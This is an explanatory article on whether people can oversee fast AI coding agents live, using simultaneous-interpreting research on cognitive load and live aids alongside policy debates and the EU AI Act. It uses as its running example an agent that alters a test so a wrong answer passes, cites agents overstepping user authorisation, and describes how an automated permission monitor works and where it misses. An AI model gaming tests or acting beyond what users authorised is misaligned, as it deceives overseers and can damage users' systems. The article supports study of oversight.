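# Real-time human oversight of fast AI agents under cognitive load

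## What a person watching an AI agent has to do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. Human oversight means that a person checks those actions and can correct or stop them. Live oversight happens while the agent is still running, and many safety plans depend on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems. Ordinary users also become overseers when an agent asks for their approval as it works.

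A developer might type "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code gives the right answers.) The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives this sequence as an example of a cycle in which the agent gathers context, acts and verifies the result. The underlying model plans throughout, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. A larger job can chain dozens of actions. As the agent works, commands, file changes and test results scroll past the developer, who can press Escape at any point to cancel what it is doing.

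### Approving, watching and reviewing

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several jobs that make different demands. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before each file edit or command and asks the person to approve that one action through a permission prompt. It waits as long as the answer takes, so the strain comes from repetition. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. They approve 97% of the prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. New sessions now usually start in a mode where an automated check blocks risky actions and allows the rest without asking the person.

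Once approval prompts are gone, a person who wants to control the run has to watch it and interrupt. Approving and watching are both live oversight, but an agent that needs approval waits for the person, whereas a watcher has to find a fault while the agent keeps working and perhaps builds further steps on it. Someone reviewing finished work doesn't have that time pressure and can reread a file as often as necessary, but any harm the agent did outside the files has already happened.

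Developers seem to prefer reviewing an agent's work to watching it in progress. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They set limits in advance, planned with the agent and checked its output afterwards, but they rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. The researchers suspect this is because the tasks were small and left little to watch. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Anthropic now describes its newer models as practical to leave running for hours, so this explanation is probably weaker today.

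### From noticing a fault to stopping it

Suppose the agent in the example cannot fix a faulty function and instead changes the test so that the wrong answer passes. A developer watching the agent has to notice the change, understand it, judge whether it is wrong, decide whether to act, and then stop the agent.

Noticing that an agent has altered a test takes sustained attention, because the change is one line in a stream of mostly correct ones. Such attention tends to fade the longer a person watches. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied instead on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. That can reveal an agent repeating itself without making progress, but it would do little to reveal a quick, tidy edit to a test.

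Understanding an edit draws on working memory, which holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. A changed line means little to someone who has forgotten what a related test was for. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an overseer must keep track of the agent's goals, its plan, the current state of the run and the actions already taken. The agent's commentary can fill gaps or mislead. One developer in the interviews estimated that 10% of the agent's explanations were wrong and said it sounded very confident in those cases too.

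Even a developer who understands the edit may find it hard to judge, because tests are sometimes wrong and correcting one can be the right thing to do. The developer needs their own standard to compare the change with, and time to think deliberately. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people do not switch easily into deliberate thought in the middle of a routine task. Meanwhile, the agent keeps producing output, and a developer who is studying the suspicious line cannot give that attention to the next twenty.

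The decision to intervene then depends on how much work it might waste. An interruption may throw away a run that was going well, and a gentle correction may not work. One of the developers said that an agent given the right context midway "doesn't get back on track", so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. People who expect to lose that much work will hesitate to intervene unless the fault is clear.

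Stopping an agent is physically easy, but how much it helps depends on the intervention window, the time between a fault becoming visible and its harm becoming irreversible. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the window for the altered test stays open long after the run. It saves no such copy for actions on remote systems such as databases, so the window there may close as soon as the command finishes. Pressing Escape cancels the running action, whereas a correction the developer types without pressing Escape reaches the agent only after its current actions finish.

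The abilities listed in the AI Act correspond fairly closely to these steps. Overseers should be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene and override, and should stay alert to automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision point. Their position paper draws on other people's research and includes no tests of overseers. Dhanorkar and colleagues found very little research on how people oversee agents in real working conditions.

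### Simultaneous interpreters as a test case

Simultaneous interpreting has a longer research record than the oversight of AI agents. A simultaneous interpreter translates a speech aloud while the speaker is still talking. The two voices overlap about 70% of the time, according to figures that Amos and Pickering (2025) cite in *A new perspective on models and theories of simultaneous interpreting*. So the interpreter has to take in new words, remember those not yet translated, speak the translation and listen to it for mistakes, all at the speaker's pace.

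An interpreter's ear-voice span is the delay between hearing something and saying its translation. Prandi (2023), in *Computer-assisted simultaneous interpreting*, reports that professionals average two to four seconds and that accuracy tends to fall when the delay is longer. The delay varies from half a second to six seconds within a single speech. In one older study that Amos and Pickering review, interpreters trailed by 5 words when the speaker spoke at 95 words a minute and by 8.5 words at 164. Both delays are about three seconds, so the interpreters had to hold more words in memory when the speech was faster.

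Simultaneous interpreting resembles watching an AI agent in ways that matter for research. The speech continues whether or not interpreters keep up, which puts them under high cognitive load, meaning that the task takes up much of their limited attention and working memory. Their errors are easy to count because researchers can compare the translation with the original speech. Experimenters have also tested interpreters with and without live aids, which are machine displays that help a person during a task. Desmet, Vandierendonck and Defrancq (2018), in *Simultaneous interpretation of numbers and the impact of technological support*, had ten students each interpret four speeches containing 20 numbers apiece, two with the numbers appearing on a screen and two without, for a total of 800 numbers. The most obvious difference between the two jobs is that interpreters talk continuously and meet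 a difficulty every few seconds, while an agent's watcher mostly sits in silence waiting for something rare.

### One large number, second by second

Numbers are notoriously difficult for interpreters. Desmet and colleagues explain that interpreters can seldom predict a number from context, that each part of it carries its own meaning, and that it cannot be paraphrased. The order of the parts may also change between languages, since German and Dutch put the units before the tens. Even in recordings from the European Parliament, interpreters got nearly one in five numbers wrong or left them out.

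Take an English speaker who says: "Last year the agency received sixty-five thousand four hundred and seventy-two applications, most of them from small firms in rural areas." At 120 words a minute, a comfortable pace for interpreting, the sentence lasts just under 12 seconds. An interpreter working into German with a delay of about three seconds would go through something like this:

| Seconds | Speaker | Interpreter (in German word order) | Still to be carried |
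|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Last year the agency received sixty- | end of the previous sentence | the opening words |
| 3–6 | five thousand four hundred and seventy- | last year received the agency | 65, thousand, 4, hundred, 70 |
| 6–9 | two applications, most of them from | five-and-sixty thousand four hundred two-and-seventy | applications, most of them |
| 9–12 | small firms in rural areas | applications, most of them from small firms | in rural areas |

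The worst stretch is between the sixth and ninth seconds. The interpreter starts saying the number before hearing its last digit, and must place that digit ahead of the seventy while listening to a phrase that changes the meaning of the sentence. Desmet and colleagues sort the errors interpreters make with numbers by type. If the number is 47, saying 74 is a transposition, saying 470 is an error in the order of magnitude, and saying "many" counts as an omission. The interpreter may also get the number right but drop "most of them", so that the audience hears that all the applications came from small firms. To avoid such errors, interpreters follow the speaker more closely when a number is coming, or write the number down.

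### Two accounts of the load

Daniel Gile, an interpreting scholar, devised his effort model to explain to students why errors and omissions like these occur. It divides the work into reception (hearing and analysing the speech), memory, production (speaking, with self-monitoring) and coordination, which moves attention between the other efforts. None of them is automatic. In the notation that Prandi gives, interpreting remains possible while

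R + M + P + C ≤ A

where the first four letters stand for the attention that each effort requires and A for the attention available. Each effort must also get enough for its own needs at that moment. In the example, memory and production claim so much between the sixth and the ninth second that reception runs short, and "most of them" is the casualty. Gile does not intend the plus signs as strict arithmetic, because the efforts overlap, and Gile (2026), in *The Effort Models*, still presents the model as a teaching device.

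Gile also proposes the tightrope hypothesis, that interpreters work close to saturation most of the time, so a small extra demand can tip them into error. Kilian Seeber of the University of Geneva thinks instead that professionals usually have capacity to spare and reach their limit only at particular points. Seeber and Kerzel (2012), in *Cognitive load in simultaneous interpreting: Model meets data*, measured interpreters' pupils, which widen with mental effort. They found that load peaked towards the end of sentences whose verb comes late, but did not rise generally. Gile replies that pupil measurements cannot detect an overload that the interpreter took steps to avoid. The evidence so far favours local peaks, which is a problem for anyone monitoring a stream of information, because load can look moderate on average and still be too high at the moment that matters.

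Gile treats attention more or less as one supply, but Seeber (2011), in *Cognitive load in simultaneous interpreting*, builds on the psychologist Christopher Wickens's theory that people have several, which differ by sense (sight or hearing), code (verbal or spatial) and stage (taking in information or responding). Tasks that draw on the same supply interfere with each other most. Someone can look at a painting while talking to a friend, but will miss part of what the friend says if they also try to follow the radio.

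Seeber turns this into a score. In basic interpreting, listening requires hearing and verbal thought, and speaking with self-monitoring requires both of those and the voice. Each requirement counts as 1, which makes 5. Each pairing of a listening requirement with a speaking requirement then adds a conflict value: 0.8 where both tasks use hearing, 0.8 where both use verbal thought, 0.7 for each of the two pairings of hearing with verbal thought, 0.4 for voice with hearing, and 0.6 for voice with verbal thought. The conflicts add 4, bringing the total to 9. According to the worked sum that Prandi reproduces, the total rises to 11.6 when the interpreter can see the speaker and to 14.8 when the interpreter also has a full transcript.

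These values come from theory, so the totals are predictions of load and leave out differences between people. Gile objects that the model does not describe what happens in the interpreter's booth. The model also has a built-in bias, because adding a source of information can never lower the score. Amos and Pickering note, as evidence against this, that listening and speaking concern the same content in interpreting, and that hearing a word can make its translation quicker to produce. Still, the idea of separate supplies is useful for thinking about agents. A developer who reads commands alongside a written commentary uses the same supply for both. A written warning would also draw on that supply, so it would compete with the reading more than a sound would.

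### Measuring cognitive load

*Cognitive load and cognitive effort* (Gieshoff and Hunziker Heeb, 2023) associates load with the complexity of the task and its material, and effort with the person's actual response. Two developers watching the same agent may face the same load even if only one of them is trying hard.

No instrument measures cognitive load directly. The simplest method is to ask people about it. The NASA Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire, has them rate mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. They need to fill it in straight after the task, and even then memory may distort their answers. Errors, omissions and pauses are more objective measures, as is worse performance on a second task done at the same time, but a steady performance can hide a great deal of effort. For simultaneous interpreters, a longer ear-voice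 span, the delay between hearing words and translating them aloud, is another common sign of difficulty, though it also depends on the speaker's pace and the languages involved.

Eye-trackers record where people look and for how long. In reading, the eye typically rests on a point for 200 to 300 milliseconds, and longer or more frequent rests suggest harder processing. But the gaze can stay on a word after attention has moved elsewhere. Brain recordings avoid that problem but have other limitations. Electroencephalography, which records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, follows changes very quickly, but jaw movements spoil the signal, so interpreters have to translate silently and leave no performance to score. Functional magnetic resonance imaging locates activity better but times it poorly, and the scanner is loud. Seeber (2013), in *Cognitive load in simultaneous interpreting: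 measures and methods*, found little agreement on which method suits interpreting best, and many researchers combine several.

An interpreter's lapse is audible within seconds, but a developer who is watching an AI agent and has stopped taking anything in looks much like one who is concentrating. To tell the two apart by performance, an experimenter has to plant faults in the agent's output and count how many the developer responds to.

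## Four views on whether live human oversight can work

Almost everyone who writes about overseeing AI agents agrees that it is hard, but they disagree about what to do. Some researchers want developers to redesign agents around the overseer's limited attention, while Anthropic and others would leave most individual decisions to automated checks. Lawmakers tend to insist that a person keep authority over consequential actions, even if that slows agents down. Critics of oversight rules argue that a person who is only nominally in charge can do more harm than good, because everyone else stops worrying. These positions overlap, and each depends on at least one claim that experiments can test.

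### Building agents around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues believe that people can oversee agents, though not with agents as companies build them now. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents make costly mistakes that neither testing beforehand nor review of the finished work reliably catches, so someone has to assess their actions while they run.
2. That person needs to follow what is happening, judge it critically and know the subject well.
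3. Long use of automated systems wears these abilities down, and present agents make it worse because their designers neglect the overseer's needs.
4. Developers and employers can protect these abilities if they give them the same priority as the agent's capability.
5. Live oversight can therefore work, but only where developers and employers build for it.

The argument for premise 1 is that developers want agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Testing long runs also costs far more than testing single answers.

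Premise 3 draws on Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation, and so is least prepared for the rare emergency that the machine can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues think the same happens to people who oversee agents, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train models partly on people's approvals, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth summaries, and overseers will be even more likely to approve later models' work without checking it.

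Much of the evidence for premise 3 is indirect. It includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model's help, which is a different task from watching an agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a risk but don't give a measured case of it.

Critics mostly attack premise 4, that design and good management can protect the overseer's abilities. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, accepts that design and management can help. For example, people may use an algorithm's advice better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. But organisations usually adopt an automated system because it outperforms people, and then ask people to check it, which can be harder than doing the original task. Training reduces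 automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Green was writing about algorithms that make predictions, and his point applies less well to some of the decisions that agents present. A developer doesn't have to be a better programmer than the agent to know that it should leave the customer database alone. The point does apply to the agent that altered a test so that a wrong answer would pass, because in that case the developer has to know the right answer.

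Mitchell and colleagues concede that better interfaces will not be enough, since an explanation can be wrong or can settle a person's opinion before they have thought for themselves. They would combine interface design with workplace measures such as breaks and job rotation, which still work when the overseer's judgement is already failing. They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because search engine users judge the results themselves, whereas agent users are expected to authorise the agent's actions.

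### Leaving single actions to automated checks

In August 2026 Anthropic argued for making automatic permission the normal way to run its coding agent:

1. People who have to approve every action stop reading and start clicking.
2. The same people do think about larger questions, such as whether a plan is sound.
3. An automated check can judge single actions at least as well as a typical user, and it does not tire.
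4. People should therefore set the limits and review plans and results, and leave routine actions to the check.

The fact that users reject far more plans than permission prompts is weak evidence for the first two premises, because most commands are routine and deserve approval, while a plan gives a developer more to disagree with. Anthropic's figures on users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let commands run without a prompt, and almost all of those users had rules broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Without an automated check, these users would realistically have no check at all. In support of premise 3, Anthropic cites an experiment in which its check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and paid testers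 blocked 13.6%.

An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains the mechanism. A separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and decides whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic hides the agent's commentary from this model so that it cannot influence the decision. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to having a person approve actions by hand. That person steps into the middle of a troubled run after a long time not watching, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

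The same post contains some of the best evidence against premise 3. In a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%. Usually it detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic calls the automatic mode "arguably a regression" for users who already review every action carefully. The company has since strengthened the check, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests that the AI safety company Apollo Research ran with artificial attacks. Premise 3 therefore looks sound if the check is compared with a typical user, but it remains unproven for a careful one.

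Premise 4 also has a gap. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command, although it adds that someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Someone who approved only the plan would miss the altered test, because the plan to fix the failing tests was reasonable. In the design that Anthropic described, edits to files inside the project also skip the check entirely, since a person can inspect and undo them later. Catching the altered test then depends on the final review.

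Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells Claude Code and ran or paid for much of the research, and its announcement promotes the automatic mode with customer stories and a claim that teams using it complete about 25% more code changes. The general idea also has support elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that people make decisions at set points based on how risky and reversible the action is, and that approval requirements loosen as an agent proves reliable.

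Even Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers rely on.

### Keeping a person in authority

For actions like those, many lawmakers would require a person's involvement whether or not a machine checks better. Their reasons concern law and responsibility more than error rates:

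1. Some actions can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, and someone must answer for them.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything, so a person must.
3. A person who understands a system and has the power to override it can control what it does.
4. That control is worth having even when it slows the system down.
5. A person must therefore keep authority over consequential actions.

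Green criticises policies that require human oversight, but he explains their appeal well. Judges and social workers are supposed to respond to individual circumstances, which fixed rules can miss. People affected by an automated decision may also get no notice of it and no real chance to challenge it. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's use of an algorithm is likely to have a high impact.

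Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns this thinking into requirements for high-risk systems. Its current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs:

- **Paragraph 1** requires providers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
- **Paragraph 2** sets the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers both intended use and misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee.
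- **Paragraph 3** requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the measures in, specify measures for the organisation that uses the system, or do both.
- **Paragraph 4** lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":
  - (a) understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
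  - (b) remain aware of automation bias;
  - (c) interpret its output correctly;
  - (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
  - (e) intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.
- **Paragraph 5** covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

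Only paragraph 5 requires approval before going ahead. Paragraph 4 concerns what overseers are able to do, and sets no minimum for the share of faults they must catch or the time they must have. A provider might argue that an agent running at full speed with a working stop button satisfies point (e). The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 could be read as requiring more, but the article does not define it. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, also calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Article 14 is therefore less strict than the view that a person must approve every consequential action, and leaves room for much of what Anthropic proposes.

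It also does not bind anyone yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses, and medical devices and machinery among the regulated products. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. An agent doing ordinary programming work probably falls into neither group.

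Companies that value speed have reason to dispute premise 4, that control is worth the delay. An objection to premise 3 is more damaging, because a person can have every power in Article 14 and still not notice when one is needed.

### Oversight in name only

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He thinks that all three approaches fail. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied who gets the blame when automated systems fail. Together their work supports this argument:

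1. Governments and companies treat the presence of a person as a safeguard.
2. People mostly cannot do the checking that the safeguard requires.
3. The person's presence therefore makes faulty systems look safe enough to adopt.
4. When such a system fails, blame falls on the person nearest to it, although others designed it and chose to use it.
5. Organisations should therefore have to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

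An agency can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign them off. Policies that call for discretion rely on people using it well, and Green gives examples where they did not. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. None of the seven policies defines "meaningful" involvement. Several suggest explaining the algorithm's output to the overseer, but experiments have found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

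Green illustrates false assurance with *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that an algorithm has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any decision, and that if it does change decisions, the court should have examined its quality instead of trusting judges to correct for its flaws.

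Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. Elish agrees that people should be accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

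During the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were more used to monitoring a plane than flying one by hand. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. American news reports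 focused on the pilots. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

Elish's most recent case is less clear-cut. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. Public attention soon shifted to the safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over in an emergency. But US investigators also named the driver's failure as the main cause, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported. The driver denied accusations that she had been distracted by her phone. Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reported that she later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. A driver who looks away deserves some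 blame, but Elish asks whether it was reasonable to make safety depend on a person in that role at all.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and press coverage focused on the manufacturer's software. Elish thinks it mattered that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had established the cause. She chose famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed.

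The second premise, that people mostly cannot do the checking, is the most open to attack. Green himself cites staff at a Pennsylvania child welfare agency who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Mitchell and colleagues, who draw on his work, blame failures of oversight largely on how organisations set up the job. Green would require a government agency to publish evidence that people can oversee the particular system it wants, and then win public approval before using it. He would neither let algorithms run unsupervised nor reject them all, and his solution does not depend on settling whether people can oversee algorithms in general.

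### Where facts could settle the argument

The four views disagree partly about values, and no experiment can show whether a person ought to be accountable for what an agent does. But they also make different assumptions about what people can do under cognitive load.

The case for building agents around the overseer depends on at least some live aids helping a person who is already near their limit. A highlighted command or a warning shows the overseer where to look, but in Seeber's model it also adds to the load. Accuracy could still rise, because a useful aid may help more than the extra load hurts.

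Whether people notice when an aid is wrong matters even more when a person is combined with an automated check. If they notice, each can catch some of what the other misses. But people who assume all is well whenever the check raises no alarm will also miss what it misses, and the overseer then adds little except someone to hold responsible. The Air France stall warning, which stopped when the stall was at its worst, is an extreme example of the misleading silence a person may have to recognize.

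Speed is the main difficulty for those who want a person to keep authority over an AI agent. When the agent acts faster than its overseer can understand, the overseer can only stop it, unless the agent has to wait before doing anything serious. Defenders of human authority can accept the wait, but they need to know how long it must be. That depends on how quickly people can check an action properly, and on whether they can keep up at all when they don't control how fast the material arrives.

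All of this assumes that the overseer keeps paying attention. Someone may check carefully for ten minutes and hardly at all after an hour. If breaks and better design can slow that decline, Mitchell and colleagues' programme is practical. If attention fades quickly whatever employers do, Green's description of nominal oversight will fit most people who watch a reliable agent for long, even those with every power Article 14 provides.

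## What live aids do to interpreters' accuracy and omissions

Researchers have tested whether live aids help people who are already near their cognitive limit by giving interpreters aids ranging from digits on a screen to a full transcript. Interpreters with such an aid get far more numbers and technical terms right. It is less clear whether they also convey more of the speaker's meaning, because most of the early experiments scored only the displayed items.

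### Numbers on a screen

Desmet and colleagues tested how much automatic number recognition could help interpreters. No such system existed yet, so they simulated one in PowerPoint, with a slide for each number in a speech. Someone moved to the next slide by hand as soon as the speaker finished saying each number. A big screen in the conference room showed the latest number in large digits, with the previous two above it.

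The ten students were postgraduates at Ghent University with five weeks of advanced training in simultaneous interpreting. Seven worked from French and three from German, all into Dutch. The speeches were about Amazon, child labour, inheritance law and natural disasters, and the researchers handed out the specialised vocabulary beforehand. Each student interpreted two speeches without the aid, then two with it.

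The students' accuracy on numbers rose from 56.5% without the display to 86.5% with it. Errors fell by 69%, from 174 on 400 numbers without the display to 54 on another 400 with it. Individual accuracy without the display ranged from 27.5% to 90%. The weaker students' error counts fell the most, but even the student who gained least made 43% fewer errors.

The display helped most with numbers that have many parts. Accuracy on complex whole numbers, such as 65,400, rose from 32% to 82%, and on decimals from 51% to 90%. Accuracy on dates and simple numbers rose from around 70% to between 85% and 89%. With the display, then, accuracy varied little between kinds of number, and the remaining errors probably had some cause other than the difficulty of the number.

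The researchers sorted the errors into seven types:

| Type of error | Example | Errors without the display | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 47 becomes "many" or disappears | 106 | 39 |
| Approximation | 47 becomes "around 50" | 39 | 4 |
| Wrong component | 47 becomes 49 | 15 | 5 |
| Transposition | 47 becomes 74 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong order of magnitude | 47 becomes 470 | 3 | 4 |
| Confusion of similar sounds | 14 becomes 40 | 2 | 1 |
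| Other or mixed | 47 becomes 740 | 5 | 1 |

Approximations inflate the total somewhat, since interpreters often round a number on purpose when they can't remember all of it. Excluding approximations, errors still fall by 63%, from 135 to 50.

Omissions fell too, from 106 to 39, but proportionally less than other errors, so their share of all errors grew from 61% to 72%. Students who could see the numbers in large digits still left out nearly one in ten of them.

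One of two explanations Desmet and colleagues offer is that some numbers come in passages so full of information that the interpreter has to drop something. A student who hears three figures in one sentence and is already behind may skip one to avoid falling further behind. Seeing the figure on the screen helps little, because the student still has to take the time to say it and fit it into the sentence.

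The other explanation is that the display makes interpreters complacent or confuses them. A student who relies on the screen for numbers may listen less closely, and then see "7.3" without knowing whether the speaker meant per cent or kilometres.

If the passages are too dense, the display does no harm and the speaker should slow down. If students listen less because of the display, it causes some of the omissions, and adding the unit or the noun to each number might prevent them. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers scored only the numbers, but two students said the display sometimes drew their attention to numbers and away from other content.

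The order of the speeches is a weakness, because the students had already interpreted two speeches before they got the display. However, the speakers talked slightly faster in the aided speeches, which should have made those harder to interpret. Practice may explain a few points of the improvement, but it is very unlikely to explain 30.

### From a perfect display to working software

The slides contained no mistakes and appeared almost immediately, so Desmet and colleagues describe their result as a ceiling on what this kind of display could achieve. Real speech recognition software sometimes misrecognises a number, misses it or displays it too late, and each such failure can directly cause the interpreter to misstate or omit a number. The risk of failure also makes the display less helpful even when the software gets everything right. An interpreter who trusts the display completely can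 stop trying to memorise numbers and concentrate on speaking. One who doesn't has to keep listening for each number and remember it long enough to compare it with the screen, which is much of the work the display could have saved.

Even so, real software has come close to that ceiling in the laboratory. *How usable are CAI tools in professional interpreting settings?* (Frittella, Prandi and Rodríguez, 2025) lists several encouraging experiments on numbers with computer-assisted interpreting (CAI) tools. In one, Pisani and Fantinuoli gave trainee interpreters a real speech recogniser, and the error rate on numbers fell from 39.8% to 14.8%. Students in the Ghent experiment still got 13.5% wrong with a perfect display. The comparison is rough because the speeches and participants differed, but imperfect recognition evidently did not cancel the benefit.

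The trial that Frittella and colleagues ran themselves went less well. Six experienced interpreters used SmarTerp, a program that recognises speech and displays numbers, names and technical terms in separate columns, during a hearing at the European Patent Office. They worked in dummy booths, with no audience relying on them. The parties spoke fast and without a script, and the researchers could not adapt the speech recogniser to the vocabulary of patent disputes, as its developers normally would.

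The interpreters were dissatisfied, above all with the support for names and numbers. They said that SmarTerp displayed obvious numbers, such as the 3 in "claim 3", but didn't help with the long patent and application numbers that they found hardest. One said the suggestions came too late to use. Patent hearings are confidential, so the researchers could not record the interpreters and had only their opinions as evidence. Still, those opinions suggest that laboratory gains may not carry over to a fast and technical meeting.

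The size of the benefit also depends on what the aid is compared with. Interpreters normally work in pairs, and the one resting often writes down numbers for the one speaking. Desmet and colleagues think this may be why interpreters at the European Parliament get less than 20% of numbers wrong, while professionals working alone in experiments get roughly 30% to 43% wrong.

Russello and Carbutto, in *Enhancing numerical accuracy in simultaneous interpreting students*, compared software with a human partner in a small pilot with novices. The software was about as good for numerical accuracy, although its delay was a limitation. An interpreter who already has an attentive partner may therefore gain much less from a display than the Ghent students did.

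### Looking up technical terms

With technical terms, unlike numbers, interpreters need a translation as well as hearing the word correctly. They prepare glossaries before an assignment but can't memorise everything, so they sometimes search the glossary while speaking. Prandi compared three ways of getting a translation during a speech.

Nine students each interpreted three English speeches into German without preparing for the topics. Each speech contained 36 technical terms. For one speech they searched a PDF glossary. For another they used InterpretBank, a program for interpreters that narrows a list of terms as they type. For the third, a simulated speech recogniser displayed each term and its translation about a second after the speaker said it, and removed them three seconds later. Prandi varied which speech went with which aid and in what order, so practice did not favour any one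 aid.

She also assessed the translation of whole sentences. Each sentence with a term was followed by a second sentence on the same subject and then a five-second pause. For both sentences, she counted complete omissions and severe errors, where the translation made no sense or meant something largely different. The table gives the median for the nine students and covers only terms that a student looked up or that the simulated recogniser displayed.

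| Measure | PDF glossary | Searchable tool | Automatic display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms translated as in the glossary or with a synonym | 73.9% | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| Sentences with a severe error | 19.9% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Sentences left out completely | 4.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Ear-voice span, in seconds | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Much of the PDF's disadvantage came from failed searches. The median student found 79% of the terms they looked for in the PDF, compared with 97% in InterpretBank. When a PDF search succeeded, students translated the term correctly about 91% of the time.

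All nine students had the longest ear-voice span with the PDF and the shortest with the automatic display, partly because they didn't have to type to use the display. Prandi expects a five-second delay to cause more errors in a real speech, where the speaker doesn't pause to let the interpreter catch up.

Students translated the terms clearly better with the automatic display than with either kind of search. For severe errors and omissions, there were so few students that Prandi could rule out chance only when comparing the automatic display with the PDF.

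Even with the automatic display, students who got about 96% of the terms right made a severe error in one sentence out of nine, sometimes despite using the right German word.

Across all three aids, the median student left out 1.1% of the sentences containing a term but 5.3% of the sentences that followed, and every student showed the same tendency. Prandi connects this with what Gile calls exported load, when the effort spent on a difficult item leaves too little attention for an easier one that follows. Scoring only the sentences with terms would miss most of these omissions.

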